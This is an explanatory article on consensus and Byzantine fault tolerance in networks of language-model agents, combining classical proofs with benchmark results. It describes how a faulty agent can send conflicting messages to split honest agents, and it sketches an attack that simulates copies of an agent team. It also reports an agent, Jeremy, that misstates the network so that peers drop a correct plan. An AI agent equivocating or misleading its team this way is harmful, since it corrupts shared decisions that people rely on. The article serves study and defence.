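# Byzantine fault tolerance and fault-free consensus in networks of language-model agents

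## The consensus problem and the kinds of fault

In computer science, consensus is the problem of getting several computers to settle on one value when they can communicate only by sending messages. Databases face it when several machines must all record a transaction or all discard it, and flight-control systems face it when redundant processors must act on a single sensor reading. The problem is usually easy while every machine works. It becomes hard when machines fail, especially when a failed machine keeps sending messages that look normal. A *Byzantine fault* is a failure in which a machine may do anything, including send false messages. A system has *Byzantine fault tolerance* if its working machines still reach a sound decision despite a limited number of such faults.

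The same problem now arises in software that runs on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Developers turn a model into an *agent* by giving it a role, some tools and a way to exchange messages, and they put several agents to work on one job. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* that several leading AI companies already deploy such teams for programming.

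Suppose five agents, A to E, run a payment service, and each controls software releases on its own group of servers. A code change is ready to deploy. A has read the code, B has run the tests, C has looked for security holes, D has checked the database changes, and E has been watching the load on the live service. A, B and E favour deploying, while C and D prefer to hold. The change alters the format in which servers store payments, and the old version cannot read the new format. The service would work if all five agents deployed or all five held, but it would break if only three deployed.

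These five form an *LLM agent network*, a group of agents that each run on an LLM and exchange messages over a fixed set of links. In *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such networks, each agent receives a description of the task and the names of its neighbours. The software then shows it the latest messages from those neighbours and prompts it to write a message to each of them. After a fixed number of these rounds, every agent gives its final answer.

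Mieczkowski and colleagues argue that the theory of distributed computing carries over to teams of LLM agents because each agent sees only its local context, works at the same time as the others, coordinates by sending messages and can fail. They say the comparison is weaker in other respects, because LLM agents write to each other in ordinary language, which is ambiguous, and their failures are often failures of meaning that occur with some probability. The classical theory tends to assume well-defined ways of failing.

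### What consensus requires

Nayak and Abraham (2019), in *What is Consensus?*, give a compact definition. Every participant starts with an input, here its opinion on the release. It *decides* when it outputs a value that it can never take back. A protocol, meaning the set of rules that the participants follow, solves consensus if it meets three requirements:

- *Agreement*: no two honest agents decide different values.
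- *Validity*: if all honest agents start with the same value, that value is the decision.
- *Termination*: every honest agent decides in the end.

An *honest* agent is one that follows the protocol. The requirements cover honest agents only, since no protocol can promise anything about what a faulty one outputs. (Validity has stronger and weaker versions, and the choice between them matters later.)

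A rule can easily meet some of these requirements and miss another. If the release team's rule is "always hold", it satisfies agreement and termination but violates validity when all five agents favour deploying. If the rule is "wait until all five votes match", it satisfies agreement and validity but violates termination, because a team split three to two waits forever. Letting each agent act immediately on its own opinion satisfies validity and termination but violates agreement if their opinions differ, which produces the mixed release that breaks the service.

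Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, named two kinds of property, *safety* properties, which state that something will not happen, and *liveness* properties, which state that something must happen eventually. The team that splits violates a safety property, while the team that waits forever violates a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, later defined liveness formally and showed that every property of a program's execution combines a safety property with a liveness property.

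Agreement and validity are safety properties. If A decides to deploy and C decides to hold, the violation happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can repair it. Termination is a liveness property. However long the agents have talked without result, they might still decide in the next round, so no finite observation proves that they never will. Experimenters therefore have to set a deadline. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had LLM agents try to agree on a number and stopped each run after 50 rounds at the latest. They counted a run as a valid consensus if the agents voted to stop while all honest agents held the same number and one of the honest agents had started with it. A vote to stop without that condition was an invalid consensus, which is a failure of safety. Running out of time was no consensus, which they treat as a failure of liveness.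 (Strictly, "decide within 50 rounds" is a stiffer demand than termination, and a run that misses it might have finished in round 51.)

Distinguishing safety from liveness matters because a network can achieve one by giving up the other. Agents that never decide anything satisfy safety but not liveness. For the payment service, that may be the better way to fail, since a late release does less harm than a mixed one, but an aircraft in flight cannot wait for a decision.

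### Rounds, links and diameter

Most of the experiments and many of the theorems assume *synchronous rounds*, in which every agent sends its messages and all of them arrive before any agent starts the next round. If a message from E has not arrived by the end of the round, the other agents can conclude that it will not arrive. Without a limit on delays, they cannot tell a dead agent from a slow one.

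The links determine which agents can talk to each other directly. If all five release agents are linked to each other, every agent can hear from every other in one round. If the links form a line, A–B–C–D–E, A's vote needs four rounds to reach E, with B, C and D passing it along. The *diameter* of a network, written D in formulas, is the number of links on the shortest route between the two agents that are farthest apart. For five agents, it is 4 in a line, 2 in a ring and 1 when every pair has a link. If the agents decide after fewer rounds than the diameter, at least one of them must do so without any information from at least one other.

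Grötschla and colleagues accordingly allow 2D + 1 rounds in their consensus task, so that every pair of agents can exchange messages at least once. The line gets nine rounds and the ring five. A question can cross the network and the answer can come back in 2D rounds, which leaves one to spare.

### From crash to Byzantine

Protocol designers write n for the number of agents and f for the largest number of faulty ones that the protocol should survive. The honest agents may know f. They do not know which agents are faulty. What a faulty agent can do depends on the type of fault, and Abraham (2019), in *The power of the adversary*, ranks the types by severity:

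| Fault | What the faulty agent may do |
|---|---|
| Crash | Stop sending and receiving for good, possibly partway through sending a batch of messages |
| Omission | Keep running while some messages to or from it vanish, without being aware of the loss |
| Byzantine | Anything at all |

Each type of fault includes the milder ones. A Byzantine agent can stop sending messages, just as a crashed agent does, so a protocol that tolerates f Byzantine agents also tolerates f crashes. A protocol that tolerates f crashes may not tolerate f Byzantine agents.

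For example, suppose the release team has direct links between all pairs of agents. Each agent sends its vote to everyone, counts all five votes including its own, deploys if at least three favour deploying, and otherwise holds. With no faults, every agent counts the same three votes for deploying, so all five deploy after one round.

Now suppose E crashes after sending its vote to A and B but before sending it to C and D. A and B count three votes for deploying and C and D count only two, so A and B deploy while C and D hold, even though no agent has sent a false vote. An omission fault that loses E's messages to C and D causes the same split, except that E keeps running and does not detect the loss. For a single crash, the agents can fix this by adding a second round in which each forwards the votes it has received, so that C and D learn E's vote from A and B.

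If E is Byzantine, that fix can fail. E tells A and B "deploy" and tells C and D "hold", so the first count splits as before. In the forwarding round, C hears from A that E voted to deploy, although E told C "hold". Either A or E has lied, but C cannot tell which from these two messages alone. Some protocols can resolve such conflicts, but in the basic setting they require that fewer than a third of the agents be faulty.

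An agent *equivocates* when it sends different messages to different recipients although the rules require the same one. Whether it can do this depends on how the network is designed. Agents in AgentsNet can equivocate because they write a separate message to each neighbour. The simulator of Berdoz and colleagues prevents it by delivering the same message to everybody. A faulty agent there may propose any number and defend it with any argument, but it cannot forge an identity or suppress messages. Berdoz and colleagues call this a restricted Byzantine model. Its faulty agents are weaker than those in the classical theorems, which matters when comparing its results with those theorems.

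A Byzantine failure can be accidental or malicious. In lecture slides on distributed systems, Blanton (2026) lists a bad bit in memory, an ordinary program bug and a malicious process as possible causes. The term "Byzantine" describes the range of behaviour that a protocol has to withstand, whatever the cause.

### Aircraft computers and Byzantine generals

The problem came out of aviation. In 1973 NASA asked SRI, a research institute in California, to build an experimental computer that could control the safety-critical functions of an aeroplane, according to SRI's history of the project, *Software implemented fault tolerance*. The crew of an airliner could then take over if a computer failed, but NASA was studying fuel-saving designs with much smaller margins of stability, which would depend on working computers at every moment. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the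 resulting machine. Several processors, typically three, run each critical task separately, and any processor that needs the result uses the majority answer.

Voting of this kind hides one processor's bad output, but keeping the processors' clocks close together was harder. Traditionally, each clock read all three and set itself to the middle value. Wensley and colleagues describe how one faulty clock can defeat this method. To put illustrative numbers on their example, suppose good clock A shows 100, good clock B shows 102, and faulty clock C appears as 99 to A and 103 to B. A reads 99, 100 and 102, and B reads 100, 102 and 103, so each keeps its own value. The two good clocks never correct each other and slowly drift apart until the system fails.

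A degraded electrical pulse can cause this if two detectors register it at slightly different times. Wensley and colleagues accepted that the worst case might look "unrealistically malicious", but they designed for it anyway and would exclude only behaviour they could prove to be sufficiently improbable. They also reported that no better method would protect a system of three clocks.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport stated the general problem in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). Each processor holds a private value. All non-faulty processors must end up with the same list of every processor's value, and the entries for the non-faulty processors must match their private values. The non-faulty processors can then reach the same decision by applying the same fixed rule to the list, such as taking a majority or an average. Lamport recalls in a later note on the paper that people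 had until then generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. He also says that colleagues at SRI had formulated the problem before he arrived, and that he often gets undue credit for it.

Lamport also named the problem. He recounts that he wanted a story for it because a story about philosophers at a dinner table had drawn so much attention to another problem in computing. The generals were Albanian at first, and became Byzantine after a colleague pointed out that Albanians might read the paper. In Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), divisions of an army surround a city, and their generals, who can communicate only by messenger, must choose a common plan such as attack or retreat. Loyal generals follow the algorithm, but some generals are traitors who may do anything, including sending "attack" to one colleague and "retreat" to another.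 All loyal generals must end up with the same plan, and a small number of traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one.

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" has the generals choose a plan by majority vote and does not define a bad plan. A few traitors can swing the vote only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. That argument is reasonable for a judgement call between attack and retreat, but much less reassuring when one of the answers is wrong.

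### An honest agent can be wrong

An honest agent follows the protocol, but its answer can still be wrong. Suppose B ran an outdated set of tests, saw them all pass, and sent the vote "deploy" to all four colleagues as the rule requires. B is honest even though its answer is incorrect. If all five agents make the same mistake, validity requires them to deploy, because they all started with that value. They then meet every requirement of consensus but take down the payment service. A Byzantine agent, by contrast, may know the correct answer and tell it to only half of the team.

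Lamport and colleagues write that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution to their problem can guarantee only that every processor uses the same value.

In SIFT, there was little difference between an honest processor and a correct one. Healthy processors running the same task on the same input should produce the same output, so one that disagreed with the others was probably broken. But LLM agents generate text partly at random, so two honest agents can read the same code change and reach opposite conclusions, which makes a dissenting vote weak evidence of a fault.

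"Honest" has a looser meaning in experiments than in the classical theory, where an agent that breaks a rule is faulty by definition. Berdoz and colleagues count an agent as honest if it is instructed to cooperate and help the group converge on one value. Their experiment measures, among other things, whether the model manages to do that round after round.

An operator who wants to know whether the release team is reliable will probably start with the easiest test, *fault-free consensus*, in which every agent follows the rules and tries to agree. Passing this test, even a thousand times in a row, does not show that the team can reach consensus when an agent is faulty. The one-round majority vote would also pass every time, but a single agent that sends two different votes defeats it.

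## Agreement when no agent is faulty

Ordinary programs can solve fault-free consensus with a few lines of code. Suppose the five release agents form a line, A–B–C–D–E, and have to agree on the hour to start a deployment. Each begins with a preferred hour. A designer could give all five the same rule: remember the earliest hour you have seen, send it to your neighbours in every round, and after four rounds use the hour you hold. Computer scientists call this *flooding*, because a value spreads from its source by one link per round.

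| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| After round 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| After round 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After round 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After round 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The value 2 starts at the far end of the line and takes all four rounds to reach A. If the agents stopped after three rounds, A would deploy at 4 and the others at 2.

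The rule works on any connected network. After k rounds, an agent holds the smallest starting value among all agents at most k links away, because each round brings in what its neighbours had learned one round earlier. Once k equals the diameter, this range covers the whole network, so all agents hold the same minimum and agreement holds. Validity holds because if all agents start with the same value, that value is the minimum. Termination holds because the agents stop after a fixed number of rounds. To set that number, they need to know the diameter or an upper limit on it (n − 1 is always enough).

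If any agreed value is acceptable, the designer can program every agent in advance to always answer 0, and the agents need no messages. This rule violates validity when every agent starts with 1, so it counts as a solution only where the agents have no starting values. One of the best-known tests of LLM agents gives them no starting values.

### Choosing a rule by talking

Both solutions depend on a designer who gives every program the same rule. Experimenters who work with LLM agents often state only the goal and leave the method to the agents, who must then reach consensus on a rule before they can use it. Suppose the release team's votes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, with 1 for deploying. An agent that takes the minimum gets 0, while an agent that takes the majority gets 1. They disagree even though each has followed a sensible rule correctly. The agents also have to settle the rule in ordinary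 language, whose ambiguity Mieczkowski and colleagues point out.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, studied this difficulty in a very small game. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. The two have not agreed on what the light means. If they had, the light would be the better choice. But if Bob reads it correctly only half the time, they gain nothing on average, while removing the wall guarantees them 5 points.

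In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning had any inherent advantage, then chose "light on" for cat. GPT-5.2 chose "light on" for dog as the natural convention. GPT-5.2 did worse when Hayler and colleagues told the models that they were playing with an identical copy of themselves, even though this information ought to help. As Alice, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal.

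Results for newer models are mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while more reasoning makes Claude Opus 5 remove it more often. Giving both players a short written statement of general coordination principles in advance did help, and the agents then consistently took the guaranteed 5 points. Providing these principles is a looser version of what the designer of the flooding program does.

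Ignorance of protocols is probably not the main obstacle to agreement. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) report building a system in which an AI agent designed, programmed and verified a new consensus protocol in about 24 hours, at an estimated cost of $199. The agent had a lot of help, including a library of known consensus mechanisms and reusable proofs, and Burgelin and colleagues argue that the work still needs human experts. But once such a protocol exists, every machine runs the same code, whereas agents that agree by conversation have to find a rule, make sure the others have the same one, and then carry it out themselves.

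### What a silent network would score

Before crediting a network's success to its conversation, one should ask how often the agents would match without exchanging any messages. Suppose each of n agents answers 0 with probability p and otherwise answers 1, independently of the rest. All of them answer 0 with probability pⁿ and all answer 1 with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that they all match is

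pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one agent answers 0 | 4 agents match | 16 agents match | 100 agents match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.00003 |
| 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

A strong tendency to answer 0 can therefore look like coordination in a small group. This is much less likely in a large group, because even if each agent has only a 2% chance of deviating, the chance that at least one deviates grows with the number of agents.

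In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments on people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement with the coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen participants pick the same option. The models matched each other more often than people did when told simply to pick an option. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Groups drawn from a single model family matched more often than mixed groups.

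More reasoning did not help here either. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote a longer, more elaborate rationale and then chose the first option on its list. This did not help the agents agree, because the experimenters had shuffled the lists.

(An index based on pairs also flatters large groups. At p = 0.98, two agents match 96% of the time, but sixteen agents all match only 72% of the time.)

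### AgentsNet

Fault-free tests usually start from AgentsNet, a 2025 benchmark. For its consensus task, Grötschla and colleagues chose "the basic setting without any faulty or Byzantine agents". After 2D + 1 rounds of messages, every agent must answer 0 or 1, and the network succeeds if all the answers are the same. The agents have no starting values, so always answering 0 would be a perfect strategy.

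Grötschla and colleagues used 27 networks, nine each of 4, 8 and 16 agents. A third were small-world networks, which have tight clusters with short routes between them, a third were scale-free networks, which have a few highly connected hubs, and a third linked agents that lay close together on a plane. Scoring was all or nothing, so a run with one dissenter among sixteen agents scored the same as an even split. The table shows the share of runs that each model solved, alongside its score for leader election, a task in which exactly one agent must answer "Yes" when asked whether it is the leader.

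| Model | Consensus | Leader election |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.67 | 0.38 |

The high consensus scores are less impressive when compared with the silent baseline. Agents that said nothing and answered 0 with probability 0.98 would average 0.83 over equal numbers of 4-, 8- and 16-agent networks, about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick did. To average 0.99 in silence, they would need to answer 0 with probability of about 0.999. That is a strong bias toward one answer, but copies of one model reading nearly the same prompt could have it.

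Leader election is better evidence than consensus that the agents used their messages, because it always fails if every agent gives the same default answer. If each agent said "Yes" independently with the same probability, exactly one would say it in at most 42% of runs with four agents and 38% with sixteen. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored far above these rates. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored well below them, so its 0.69 on consensus may be partly due to a default answer.

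In the AgentsNet transcripts, some groups settled on a strategy only when no rounds were left to carry it out. In other groups, an agent assumed a strategy at the start and followed it to the end without telling its neighbours.

Grötschla and colleagues also found that agents generally accept what their neighbours say. In one run, four o4-mini agents, all linked to one another, had to choose coordinators so that every link had a coordinator on at least one end. Three of them had worked out the layout and planned to appoint three coordinators. In the last round the fourth, Jeremy, wrongly announced that the network was a star with Jeremy at the centre, and offered to be the only coordinator. Two of the three dropped the correct plan and agreed. The other, Danielle, noticed that Jeremy's claim contradicted what the others had said and kept to the original plan, under which Danielle was not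 a coordinator. Jeremy was therefore the only coordinator, and the links among the other three had none.

Nobody had instructed Jeremy to mislead anyone. In a fault-free network this trust is mostly an advantage because good proposals spread quickly, but mistakes spread the same way. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports 2,677 runs in which a group reached its decision in a flawed way. Of these, 1,913 involved premature consensus, where agents settled too early or followed the majority without checking the answer.

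### Larger groups

Grötschla and colleagues then tested networks of 20 to 100 agents, using only Gemini 2.0 Flash. Success fell steadily with size and was near zero at 100 agents on every task. The scoring exaggerates this decline because it is all or nothing. If each of 100 agents ended on the common value with probability 0.97, independently of the others, they would all match in only 5% of runs. The benchmark's partial-credit scores cannot show whether most agents agreed, because for consensus they are also all or nothing.

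Stronger models had already done better in an easier setting. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly assigned each of 50 agents one of two equivalent options as its initial opinion. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw all the others' current opinions and chose again. After each agent had taken about ten turns, groups running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus were unanimous in all 20 simulations, while groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never were.

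De Marzo and colleagues explain the difference with a single number, β, which they call the majority force. Let m be the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. In a group of 50 split 30 to 20, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 3 joins the majority with probability 0.77. With β = 0.5 the probability is 0.55, little better than a coin toss.

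The formula also shows why agreement is harder in large groups. Even in a unanimous group, an agent switches to the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β) on each turn. With N agents, one full set of turns produces about N × e^(−2β) such switches, which stays below one only if β is greater than half the natural logarithm of N. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. β also fell in most models as the list of opinions grew. It dropped below the threshold at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was still above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group tested.

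Those agents could see everyone, whereas agents in AgentsNet see only their neighbours, which seems to matter a great deal. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reports a rerun of the AgentsNet tasks with 4 to 100 agents. Only networks with links between every pair of agents reached consensus consistently, and they did so in three rounds at every size. With 100 agents, a small-world network used 10.7 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and failed, while the fully linked network used 2.6 million and succeeded. The paper attributes the failures to sparse links, which it says create clusters that cannot merge. Sparse links cannot be the whole explanation, because flooding would have produced consensus in every one of these networks within the 2D + 1 rounds allowed. The results are also worse than those Grötschla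 and colleagues obtained on the same families of networks, and they rest on one run per configuration.

For the newest models, the evidence on group size is indirect because it comes from planning rather than consensus. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents plan physical tasks together, the performance of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable as teams grew, while weaker open models got worse. This suggests that the decline AgentsNet recorded for one inexpensive model is a poor guide to current models.

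### Agreeing on a number

A choice between 0 and 1 leaves little room for disagreement. Berdoz and colleagues found that agreement is less reliable when agents must settle on one number from a range, even without faulty agents. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked 15 fully linked agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and were told to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. With no faulty agents, they all agreed in 60% to 90% of trials, depending on the settings. The flooding program would have reached agreement in one round every time.

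Anand and Pappas then had software discard the six highest and six lowest proposals before each agent saw them. This trimming filter comes from earlier work on protecting networks against faulty agents, but it also helped when no agent was faulty. All ten trials ended in agreement. Ten trials is not many, but it seems fairly clear that the filter helped because agents that see only the middle values have much less to disagree about.

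Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested whether agents told to move towards each other behave roughly like a program that averages, using eight open models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. In each of 73,080 exchanges, a model held some degree of belief in a statement, read another agent's view and revised its own. An averaging agent whose belief is 0.4 ends up between 0.4 and 0.6 after reading a view of 0.6, but these models sometimes overshot the other agent's view or moved away from it. When Dhayalkar simulated populations of 10,000 agents with the measured behaviour, those based on four of the eight models ended up confident in false statements, with no faulty agent present. All eight models are small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

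### Pooling facts and reconciling them

The most informative fault-free results on recent models come from *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026), which tested three GPT-5.6 models and three Claude 5.5 models. The agents had to decide how many workers a business needed in each of three roles. All received the same description of the normal workload, and each also received one private fact about the coming week. They exchanged estimates and explanations for ten rounds. The group's decision for each role was the median of its members' final estimates.

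In the pooling task, four agents each held a fact that changed the numbers, and the correct answer took account of all four. The reconciliation task had six agents. Adding everything up gave the wrong total, because two of the facts described the same contract in different units and a third cancelled a contract that a fourth had added.

For some roles in the pooling task, all the private facts changed demand in the same direction, so the correct answer lay outside the range of the first estimates. In those cases, a program that flooded the smallest estimate would make all the agents agree on a wrong number. The agents have to flood the facts and then each work out the answer from the full list, much as Pease, Shostak and Lamport's processors did with their list of private values.

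Gao counted a run as a joint success if the median was within one worker of the correct answer for every role and no two agents differed by more than one worker on any role. With explanations allowed, 220 of 240 pooling runs met both conditions, but only 92 of 240 reconciliation runs did.

| Model | Pooling | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
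| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The gap between models on the second task is large, but it may be due as much to these particular puzzles as to the models. The 40 runs in each cell are five repeats of the same eight problems, and Gao requested low reasoning effort throughout.

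Gao never asked the agents to agree. The agents knew that each of them held a fact and that the median would decide, so an agent who could see that the median was already right had no reason to change its own estimate. In 72 of the reconciliation runs, the median was accurate while the members still disagreed, and counting those runs as failed attempts at consensus would be unfair. The joint figures measure how often agreement came about as a by-product of solving the problem. A group told to agree might do better, or might agree sooner on a wrong answer.

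Joint successes depended mostly on explanations. When agents could send only their numbers, joint successes fell to 8 of 240 runs in pooling and 1 of 240 in reconciliation. Adding a fixed sentence with no facts in it produced no joint successes, so extra text alone did not help. In 37 of the numbers-only reconciliation runs, the agents agreed on an inaccurate answer. Of the 193 reconciliation runs with explanations that were accurate at some point, 37 later lost that accuracy at least once, although some of them recovered it.

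The same weakness appears on a larger scale in *SILO-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark in which each agent holds only part of the data needed for an answer. The agents exchanged many messages but often failed to derive a correct answer from them. On the hardest tasks, no group of more than 50 agents succeeded.

### One faulty agent against the minimum rule

Flooding the minimum has none of these problems. It provably reaches agreement when no agent is faulty, so it would pass any fault-free test, however long. But a single faulty agent among four is enough to break it.

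In a network of four agents with links between every pair, the diameter is 1, so the minimum rule needs one round. Three honest agents, A, B and C, all start with 1. The faulty fourth agent sends 0 to A and 1 to B and C. A has three 1s and a 0, so it takes the minimum and decides 0. B and C have only 1s and decide 1. Agreement fails because A differs from B and C, even though all three applied the rule correctly. Validity also fails, because all the honest agents started with 1 and A decided 0.

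Adding a round does not fix the rule. If the faulty agent sends its 0 in the first round, A passes it on in the second and all three honest agents decide 0. They agree, but on a value that none of them started with. However many rounds there are, the faulty agent can also wait until the last one and send the 0 only to A, which then has no time to pass it on. Agreement and validity then both fail again.

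"Always answer 0" would withstand this attack because it ignores messages. But it gives the wrong decision here even without any misbehavior, since all three honest agents started with 1. To respect their starting values when those can differ, the agents have to use each other's messages. Under the minimum rule, a single false message can override everything else an agent has received. A better protocol can protect these four agents because only one of them, fewer than a third, is faulty.

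## How many Byzantine agents can be tolerated

Three agents cannot protect themselves against one Byzantine agent among them, whatever protocol they use. In general, n agents can reach consensus despite f Byzantine ones if and only if

n ≥ 3f + 1,

which means that fewer than a third of them may be faulty. Pease and colleagues proved both halves of this theorem in 1980. By this rule the release team of five can survive one Byzantine agent. Adding a sixth member would not help, because a team needs seven to survive two.

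The theorem holds under conditions that Lamport and colleagues later set out explicitly. Every message arrives unaltered, its recipient knows which agent sent it, and an agent can tell when an expected message has not come. The agents work in synchronous rounds and all have direct links to each other. Messages are *oral*, meaning that the sender controls the entire content. If A tells C "E voted to deploy", nothing in the message proves that E did. (Digital signatures would supply that proof and change the limit, and so would missing links or unpredictable delays.)

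### From votes to a single order

Both halves of the proof are easier to follow for a simpler problem, in which one general, the commander, sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. Lamport and colleagues set two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

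Agents that can solve this problem can also solve consensus. Each agent takes a turn as commander and sends its own vote to the others. This gives the honest agents the shared list that Pease and colleagues required, and each chooses the majority vote in that list. If all honest agents started with the same vote, that vote fills at least n − f places, which is more than half, so validity holds.

The conversion also works in the other direction. A commander can send an order to everyone, and all the agents then run a consensus protocol on the orders they received. A limit on one problem therefore also applies to the other.

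### Three generals and one traitor

Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander and then hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether the commander or Lieutenant 2 is lying.

| | If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor | If the commander is the traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's order to Lieutenant 1 | attack | attack |
| Commander's order to Lieutenant 2 | attack | retreat |
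| Lieutenant 2's report to Lieutenant 1 | "retreat" (a lie) | "retreat" (the truth) |

Lieutenant 1 sees the top and bottom rows but not the middle one, so the two columns look the same. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to attack, so Lieutenant 1 must also attack in the other case.

But when the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 is loyal and has the same problem. The commander ordered it to retreat, but Lieutenant 1 reports that the commander said "attack". Lieutenant 2 can't rule out that the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 is lying, so it must retreat, while Lieutenant 1, who is also loyal, attacks. Roughgarden (2021) explains in lecture notes that an honest agent may be able to work out that one of the other two is faulty, but not which one, because either could be framing the other.

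Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be suspicious of this argument, even though its conclusion is correct, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The argument covers only one exchange of reports, but the lieutenants could go on questioning each other for many rounds, and a traitor might eventually slip up. A proof has to show that the traitor can keep the story consistent for as long as the protocol lasts. Pease and colleagues did this by specifying every message in the conflicting situations, and they showed that even an unlimited number of rounds would not help.

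### A ring of six

Fischer, Lynch and Merritt published a neater proof in 1986. A 2019 post on the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts presents it as a strategy that a faulty agent could follow.

Suppose some protocol did let three agents, A, B and C, reach consensus despite one Byzantine agent. Make a second copy of each agent, A′, B′ and C′, and connect all six in a ring:

A – B – C – A′ – B′ – C′ – back to A.

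In the ring, each agent exchanges messages with one agent of each of the other two kinds, as the protocol requires. A, for example, has links to B and C′, and it cannot tell C′ from C. Suppose A, B and C start with 1, A′, B′ and C′ start with 0, and all six run the protocol.

The protocol was not designed for a ring, so it does not have to make all six agents agree, but any two neighbours are in the same position as two honest agents in a team of three. A and B receive exactly the messages they would receive if C were Byzantine, simulated C, A′, B′ and C′, and sent messages from the simulated C to B and from the simulated C′ to A. The protocol must withstand any behaviour by C, including this, so its requirements apply to A and B. The same reasoning works for every other pair of neighbours.

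| Neighbours in the ring | Starting values | Faulty agent that could imitate the rest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 and 1 | C | Both decide 1, by validity |
| B′ and C′ | 0 and 0 | A | Both decide 0, by validity |
| C′ and A | 0 and 1 | B | Both decide the same value, by agreement |

A and C′ must decide the same value, but A decides 1 and C′ decides 0. This contradiction shows that no such protocol exists. The argument holds for any number of rounds and any message content, so it covers the cases that the two-lieutenant version left open.

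The proof also describes an attack. As a later post on Decentralized Thoughts (2021) puts it, "Lower bounds in distributed computing are protocols for the adversary". The faulty agent only has to run extra copies of the other agents and pass on what they write, so it does not need to be cleverer than the people who designed the protocol. An attacker who knew the model and prompts behind a team of LLM agents could try the same attack with extra copies of the model.

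A protocol that uses randomness and is allowed to fail occasionally could not do much better. Suppose validity and agreement may each fail with probability below one third. In the ring, A then decides 1 and C′ decides 0, each with probability above two thirds. Both happen together with probability above one third, so A and C′ disagree more often than the protocol allows.

### Larger groups

Three agents cannot tolerate one traitor, and Lamport and colleagues show that six therefore cannot tolerate two, which is the same proportion.

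Suppose six agents had a protocol that reached consensus despite any two traitors. Three real agents could run it by each simulating two of the six. If one of the three were a traitor, it would control only two simulated agents, which the protocol can withstand. The other four simulated agents would therefore reach consensus, and each honest agent would adopt the decision of the two it simulates. The three real agents would then have reached consensus despite one traitor, which is impossible.

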